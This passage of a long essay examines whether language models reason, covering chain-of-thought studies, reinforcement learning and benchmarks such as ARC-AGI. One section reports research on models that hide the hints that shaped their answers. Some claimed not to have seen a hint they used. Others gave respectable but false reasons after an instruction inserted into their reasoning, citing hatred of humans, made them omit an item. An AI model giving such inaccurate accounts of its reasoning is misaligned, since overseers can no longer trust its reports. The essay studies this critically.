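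*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this result. If someone replaces a model's written steps with text that doesn't depend on what they said, such as dots or a repeat of the question, the model can do no better than the best computation with a fixed number of parallel stages, regardless of its training. By the same reasoning, if the logs in the maze experiment carried no information about the maze, the model solved its mazes without a long series of steps that built on one another.

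Their main test case is mathematically the same as the dodecahedron problem. Small transformers trained on written positions solved sequences of up to 128 turns perfectly. When the researchers replaced the written positions, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is what guessing among 60 positions would give. Without written steps, networks could follow about 8 turns with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

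He and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the problem in words. With its own written reasoning, the model got 62% right for four turns and 29% for eight, but without it, the model got at most 3%. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because a single pass can in principle handle four turns. The model also failed without written steps on related problems that a single pass can solve at any length. The architecture therefore makes some written steps necessary, but a particular model needs others only because it hasn't learned to manage without them.

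Replacing the written reasoning with filler lowered four open models' accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. Part of the reason is that the reasoning often states the answer before it ends. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on one set of problems, the model got 33% right, and the kept text already contained the answer to 38% of the problems. Shuffling the sentences of the full text barely changed accuracy, since the model could still find the sentence with the answer. The order may still have mattered while the model was writing the reasoning.

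Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, changed the text before the model had finished reasoning. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and over 99% of the answers included an expected item, such as Einstein. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning that told it to leave that item out. In some trials, the reason given was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. In those trials, the expected item appeared in only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of the lists from each of two Qwen3 models.

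These models clearly use their reasoning text. But the inserted sentence was an instruction, and following an instruction is easier than drawing a conclusion from an argument. Changing a number in a model's written multiplication, as in the 17 × 24 example, would be a stronger test.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

Written reasoning can affect an answer and still omit what decided it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints appealed to the user's opinion, and others claimed to come from information about the test. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Over 41,832 runs, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the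 user's opinion.

Researchers reported such omissions in earlier models in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which newer reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they had not seen one.

Hao and colleagues found even less disclosure when they asked a model directly why it had left out Einstein or another expected item. After the hostile reason was inserted, Qwen3-8B gave the real cause 1.0% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5.1% and Qwen3-235B 17.9%. The models instead gave respectable reasons, such as covering a variety of fields. When the inserted reason was milder, such as the claim that political propaganda had misused Einstein's name, the rates rose to 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. The models therefore gave the real cause more often when it sounded acceptable, though an inserted sentence caused the omission in both cases.

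One reply, from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a student glimpses 408 on a neighbour's paper, then multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 408. Her working doesn't mention the glimpse, but she may really have taken every step in it. The reply doesn't help when the hint points to a wrong answer and the model writes an argument for it, because that argument can't be the whole reason for the conclusion.

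### How well people explain themselves

People also give false reasons for what they do. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

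In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. Most of the time people didn't notice the switch. Some justified the choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

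Given these findings, a model's inaccurate explanations aren't enough to show that it isn't reasoning, since by that standard people often don't reason either. The explanations are still inaccurate, even if people's are too.

The human comparison also fits some of the experiments better than others. The shoppers explained their choices afterwards, as the models did when Hao and colleagues asked about Einstein. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, so it is more like the notes someone makes while doing long division. Those notes usually leave out a lot, as a chain of thought does, but the answer may depend on every number in them.

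### Written steps as evidence of understanding

Written steps are not evidence of understanding just because they are useful or accurate. The prompt for Qwen3-32B listed where each turn would take the object from every position, so a perfect solver only had to look up one entry after another. The man in Searle's Chinese room could do this without knowing that the symbols stood for positions. Understanding also doesn't have to appear in writing. For example, Claude used a representation of a spider to answer a question about legs without naming the animal.

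The maze experiment shows that a correct answer can follow bad reasoning. It doesn't support premise (3) of the sceptical argument, that good reasoning text isn't evidence of understanding, because the swapped logs weren't good reasoning text. They had the right format, but anyone who checked them against the maze would have found mistakes. The experiment does count against taking a fluent style, or a phrase like "aha", as a sign that the model has realised something.

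Checking that the steps are valid and that the answer depends on them gives better evidence that the model is carrying out the written procedure, but not that it chose the procedure itself. In Malach's theorem, the training text supplies the whole procedure, and the predictor only has to learn to execute each step. A model that writes a valid proof of a theorem unlike anything in its training text also has to find steps that fit together. The proof is then evidence that the model can do more than follow a known method, even if its account of how it found the proof is wrong.

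## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond imitation

Premise (1) of the sceptical argument is that training fits a model to human text. This is true of a base model, but the systems that now write proofs were also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them. If this training creates new abilities, the sceptical argument leaves out one of their sources. Some researchers think the training mostly makes models more reliable at things they could already do.

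### Rewarding what works

The training needs problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with a known answer or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program marks them. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes training in which a correct attempt scores 1 and any other scores 0. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in successful attempts a little more likely and the tokens in failed ones a little less likely, and the updated model attempts new problems.

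DeepSeek, a Chinese company, sets the size of each change by comparing an attempt with the others at the same problem. An attempt that earns r gets the score

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean reward for the group and s is its standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, it scores 3.87, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one. If all 16 fail, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem.

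Nothing in this formula refers to human writing. Suppose nine out of ten people who answer a trick question online get it wrong. A base model minimizes its loss by giving the wrong answer 90% of the time, which would earn an average reward of 0.1. The reward is highest if the model always gives the right answer, however it is worded. DeepSeek adds a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but it replaces that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slows the drift from human text without stopping it.

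### DeepSeek-R1

The company's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes R1-Zero, a model trained this way without worked human solutions. DeepSeek took a base model with 671 billion parameters and told it only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

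On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer over repeated attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its reasoning grew longer during training, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common as the model went back over its steps. Accuracy also jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, as one would expect if written steps add computing power.

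R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning more readable and more like a person's writing, but slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before its reinforcement learning. After this fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning then raised its score to 79.8%.

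R1-Zero's base model had still been trained on a great deal of written reasoning. DeepSeek says the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then identified and strengthened the good ones. R1-Zero is therefore evidence that a model can get much better at reasoning without new examples to copy, but not that it can learn to reason without any examples at all.

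### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether models trained this way can solve problems that their base models can't. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of solving the problem is

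1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The number of attempts can reverse a comparison. Imagine a base model with a 2% chance per attempt on every problem, and a trained model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest:

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who needs a single answer. But training has made it reliable only on problems that the base model could already solve sometimes, and it can no longer solve a fifth of those.

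Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. One of their base models, Qwen2.5-7B, has 7 billion parameters. On 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on, it did as follows:

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
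| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME, another trained version of this model solved 19 of the 30 problems when given many attempts, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these resembled the solutions the base model was most likely to write. They concluded that current reinforcement learning doesn't go beyond the base model's abilities.

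Imitation did better than reinforcement learning in one comparison. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter base model on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 raised the smaller model's score no matter how many attempts it was allowed. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the answer to a given problem 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME problems that were difficult to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for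 the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The pattern also appeared in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

These counts are small and may be too high. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of correct reasoning. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. When it subtracts one total from the other, the two mistakes cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The model's method was sound, but it was lucky to get the right answer. Luck probably explains some of the base models' successes, though not the results in coding.

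### Longer training and longer solutions

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite these gains. When the researchers restricted training updates to a group of hard problems, the score over 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

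Some individual problems must switch between unsolved and solved by chance. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so it could easily fail one set of attempts and succeed in the next without any training in between. Chance is less likely to explain a higher score on a whole benchmark.

Better execution of familiar steps can also let a model solve new problems, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 70% of the time succeeds about once in 55 million attempts, by the arithmetic behind janus's table, so 256 attempts would almost certainly not detect the ability. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Practice on shorter problems could produce this improvement without teaching the model any new kind of step.

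### Combining old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 operations on strings of letters, under meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if one operation removes repeated letters and another reverses a string, applying both to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit". They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, and tested it on operations that had not appeared in those problems.

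Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three operations and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single operations alone produced almost no gain on these problems. A model fine-tuned to imitate correct solutions to the two-operation problems never got more than 2.6% of the three-operation problems right. On problems with five operations, a model trained with reinforcement learning on both single operations and pairs beat its starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 with 1,024. On easy problems, its lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the base models could already solve most of the problems in those tests, so learning anything new would have earned them little extra reward.

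The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, although the model had no reinforcement learning on the game. The skill carried over only if the model had already learned the game's basic steps.

Llama had probably read a lot of code in which one function is applied to the result of another, and fine-tuning on single operations may then have taught it to apply only one. Before reinforcement learning on combinations, more than half of its errors on three-operation problems came from ignoring the combination, and afterwards none did. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine new operations reliably, but the general idea of combining functions could still have come from text.

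Models seem to need practice in combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually couldn't combine them, and that accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers chained mathematics problems so that each problem required the answer to the one before. A model with 4 billion parameters that practised on chains of two got 69% right on chains of three, compared with 40% without that practice. Three larger models gained between 10 and 27 percentage points. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

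Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve problems with more numbers than their training problems had, and could arrange the operations in new ways, though some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

A later experiment gives better support to the view that reinforcement learning only selects. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the starting number and working backwards from the result. Working forwards suits puzzles that ask for the result, and working backwards suits puzzles that ask for the starting number. A model taught both methods picked between them at random and got about 80% of short puzzles right. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles taught it when to use each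 method, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models taught only the forward or only the backward method levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and no new method appeared. This is good evidence of selection, but it comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and at most 1,000 training steps.

### What would show that training creates abilities

The sceptical argument gets less support than it seems to from some people's view that language models are still text predictors and that reinforcement learning only teaches them which of their predictions to use. If reinforcement learning only selects among predictions, then fitting Qwen2.5-7B to text had already enabled it to solve, at least occasionally, most of the competition problems in Yue and colleagues' test. That counts against conclusion (5), that a closer match to human text is not progress toward AGI. If reinforcement learning creates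 abilities, (5) could still be true of text prediction alone, but it would have little bearing on current systems.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing good answers. One reason is that, under DeepSeek's scoring formula, the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. But success on easier problems can change the model enough that it begins to solve harder ones.

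A base model gives some probability to every string of tokens, so giving some probability to a solution isn't enough to show that it already had the ability to solve the problem. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, started with random play and became stronger than any human without studying human games. A random player has a tiny chance of playing a brilliant game, but that doesn't mean it has the skill to do so. Each round of training selected among moves the program could already make and changed which moves it was likely to make next, which suggests that repeated selection can create an ability.

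A convincing case in a language model would need a method that the base model doesn't use in, say, a million attempts, even on short problems. Short problems matter because a long solution can be rare simply from having many steps. If the trained model then used the method regularly, without having seen it in any text, it would be misleading to say that training had only selected it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment was a small test of this kind, because the models taught one method could have discovered the other, but didn't.

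Researchers could also look for new mechanisms inside a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) scored internal features by their connection with reasoning. It found 13 whose scores were indistinguishable from zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end, and suggests that training built the corresponding behaviours from scratch. But a feature might already exist in the base model and only later become involved in reasoning. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the base model lacks the feature and that disabling it in the trained model removes the new ability.

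## How models do on problems unlike their training text

If a language model only approximates its training text, its accuracy should fall as problems differ more from that text, even when a person would find them no harder. Several research groups reported such drops between 2023 and 2025. Some of those results do not hold for newer models, and much of the dispute is now about how far the test problems differ from the training text.

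### Common answers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text. One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding method is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

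Bayes' rule helps to explain what this shows. The probability that a coded text c stands for a message m is

P(m | c) ∝ P(c | m) P(m)

where P(m) is how common the message is and P(c | m) is how well it fits the coded text. For a system that decodes perfectly, P(c | m) is zero for every message but the right one, so it doesn't matter how common the message is. GPT-4's decoding was evidently unreliable, and it filled the gaps with likely English, as people do when they read bad handwriting. It was still decoding, though, because pure guessing would almost never produce an unlikely sentence.

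McCoy and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the message was, ranging from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely. A model that can run code avoids the problem, since a few lines of Python decode any message.

### School problems with new numbers

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for a similar weakness in school mathematics. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they took 100 word problems from a popular test and wrote 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Anyone who understands a problem about 12 apples can also solve it with 17 pears. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. The drop was about nine percentage points for one small model but less than one for GPT-4o. Desi Ivanova and colleagues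 pointed out that the new versions often had larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder.

The Apple researchers also stressed how much scores varied between the 50 sets of questions, but chance alone produces gaps this large. One model that got about 80% right had a gap of more than 12 points between its best and worst sets. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 independent questions right, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the gap between its best and worst of 50 sets is typically about 18 points.

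Another of their experiments, which is harder to dismiss, added irrelevant remarks to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, since small ones count too, yet some models subtracted five. The remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 points, and by about 17 for an early version of o1. School problems rarely contain unneeded numbers, so these models had apparently learned to use every number they were given. Children learn to do this too. The kiwi problem has since become famous, so a current model's correct answer to it would prove little.

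### Puzzles that grow

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

On small puzzles the reasoning models had no advantage over ordinary ones, and on medium ones they did better. On large ones both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Telling them the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. The researchers suggested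 that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training.

Alex Lawsen replied that the study marked models wrong for failing to solve some river crossings that were impossible. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limit, and that models could write a short program to produce them.

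The limit on output length explains only part of the collapse. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough to solve twelve discs, which takes 4,095 moves, but accuracy fell to about zero by ten discs. Accumulated errors explain more. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 97% chance of solving five discs, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve, so a steady, low error rate could produce a sudden collapse. It wouldn't explain the shorter reasoning, which suggests that the models had stopped carrying out the method.

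Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran parts of the study later in 2025. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible puzzles, but they still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. Eight discs take 255 moves, and few people would write those out without a mistake either, though Gary Marcus thinks a machine should do better than people at this. By November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had solved the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They had fresh copies of a small model vote on each move. Their prompts supplied the strategy, so the result is evidence that models can be made to follow a method reliably, but it doesn't show whether they could have found the method themselves.

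### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

All these tests measure skill at a task. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough data or enough hand-written rules. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Leaving out the weights and averages over tasks, his formula gives a system credit for each skill it acquires in proportion to

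G / (P + E)

Here P is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, E is the experience it gets with the task, and G is how far the task requires it to go beyond that experience. On this definition, a chess master who needed one year to learn the game is more intelligent than one who needed ten. Chen, Belkin and colleagues, in their reply in Nature, treat that difference in learning time as irrelevant. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency but accepts that efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

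Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply that rule to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles use no language and little knowledge beyond basic geometry and the idea of an object, which keeps P small and roughly equal for everyone. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which keeps E small.

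For five years the puzzles were very hard for language models. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says base models still did poorly in March 2026. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

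A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. People take about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from the original set. At the end of that year, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the same style and train it on its own verified solutions. The private test puzzles then resemble ones the model has practised on, even though it has never seen them. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think knew the number code that ARC's files use for colours. The model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the foundation's prompt mentioned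 neither ARC nor what the numbers stood for. The model had clearly learned about ARC puzzles, but this doesn't show how many it had practised on or how much the practice helped.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Most of the games are private, and the foundation deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

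It also had a test for novelty. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could win both and was less than half as long as separate programs for each game joined together. This again relies on compression, because two games that share a rule can share the code for it.

Scores depend on the number of actions a player uses. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the model takes a, its score for the level is

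S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The foundation stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would get about 4%. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Even with such harsh scoring, that model must have left nearly all the levels unfinished.

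The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. It kept only the games that met this standard.

### From half a percent to nearly all

By July, the best score under the same basic conditions was 30.16%, from Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a game. The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember.

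With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down for itself. OpenAI had complained about this kind of setup in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported much better results after letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. The Decoder quotes ARC Prize's answer that official scores need a standard method without any company's special settings. ARC Prize now reports both, and calls the version with the company's own memory features the Provider Adapter. Astra's results depended on how much reasoning the testers told it to do:

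| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two models ran on different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. But the title goes too far, because the Provider Adapter gives the model a memory of its own reasoning and no information about the games. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their own thinking.

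A harness can reveal a strategy to the model, as the foundation found in March. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Astra, by contrast, scored near-perfectly across the private games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but that explanation doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter.

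Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had thought that models might learn to finish the games but would need far more exploration than people, which it says is still true of brute-force methods. Astra instead seemed either to miss how a game worked or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

Its notes show that it recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its next moves in a compact notation that it made up as it went along. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others for fighting and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. If understanding means having the right internal model, this is good evidence of it, because its model of the game was new and could be proved wrong by playing.

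By late November, other companies had caught up. ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These figures are probably comparable with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%.

### Practice, price and what carries over

Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games these models had practised on. The leaderboard contains a reason to think that success on one kind of ARC test needn't carry over to another:

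| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small nearly matches Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the grid puzzles but fails almost completely at the games. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap. But if the grid puzzles measured a general ability to learn new things, a model that solves four fifths of the hard ones should score more than 2.55% on the games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. This looks right for Inkling. It could also be true of Astra and the games, though nobody yet has a next test that Astra fails.

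Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the scores of open Chinese models similarly fell by tens of percent overnight when the firm Artificial Analysis switched to many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks for its popular index of AI ability. Those models may have been tuned to the old tasks, or the new tasks may be harder.

Price also matters if intelligence is a kind of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found systems with similar accuracy on ARC whose costs differed more than a thousandfold. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried. This comparison is more about economics than about understanding, because prices fall quickly and a system that solves a game slowly or expensively has still solved it.

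Astra needed little experience with each game, so E in Chollet's formula was small. But P should include whatever Astra learned in training, which used vastly more text than any person reads and perhaps thousands of practice games. The designers tried to make that knowledge useless by avoiding words, symbols and familiar games. Unless they succeeded, counting actions overstates Astra's efficiency, and only Astra's developers are in a position to find out whether they did.

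### Mathematics without a published answer

New mathematics is a stronger test in one respect, because if nobody has proved a theorem, the model cannot have read its proof.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems, and its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to take specialists weeks. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches 42 of the 43 problems left after Epoch removed or corrected faulty ones. The result invites suspicion because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems. But Epoch kept some of them back, and a model that misses only one problem must have solved nearly all of those too. Still, the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew the answers, so solving them required only ideas within reach of existing mathematics.

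Open problems remove that limit, though people can be wrong about which ones are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched known text and found solutions that other people had published, which was still useful. In January 2026 AI systems produced a proof for another Erdős problem, number 728, and nobody could find an earlier one in the literature. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, considered it a milestone but noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed.

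That intermediate case may be the most common one. Much of what human mathematicians publish consists of new proofs that use only familiar techniques.

OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem from the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected no matter which single link is removed, it has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In October 2026 OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. This check rules out gaps in the argument, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

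### What the results do to the prediction

The simple prediction that models would fail on unfamiliar problems has held up poorly. In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* cited the "persistent difficulty" of ARC puzzles as what its sceptical analysis predicted. The best models have now nearly overcome that difficulty on the static puzzles. Also in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovation were well out of reach. Six months later, Astra was adapting to the foundation's games more efficiently than most people, though the games don't test major innovation.

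A sceptic can reply that the new problems were familiar after all, since mazes, switches and patrolling guards are common in text and code, and Astra may only have recombined them. This is quite possible, but it weakens the sceptic's position. Matching abstract enough to cover private games and unproved theorems is not the kind meant in premise (2), and a child who works out a new game also recombines things she knows. And if people call a problem familiar whenever a model solves it, no result could count against the prediction. Anyone who defends the prediction has to say in advance which problems are unfamiliar. Chollet did so with ARC, and the best models now solve his problems.

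Those on the other side can infer that such models do more than retrieve answers, but not that predicting text was enough, because reinforcement learning also played a part, as it did in the Olympiad results. Base models on their own still did poorly even on the original ARC puzzles.

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. In March, the foundation argued that reasoning models do well only in fields where the base model already knows a lot and a program can check the answers exactly. The results so far fit that claim, since a program can check both the games and the formal proofs exactly.

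## Whether a model can master a new subject after training

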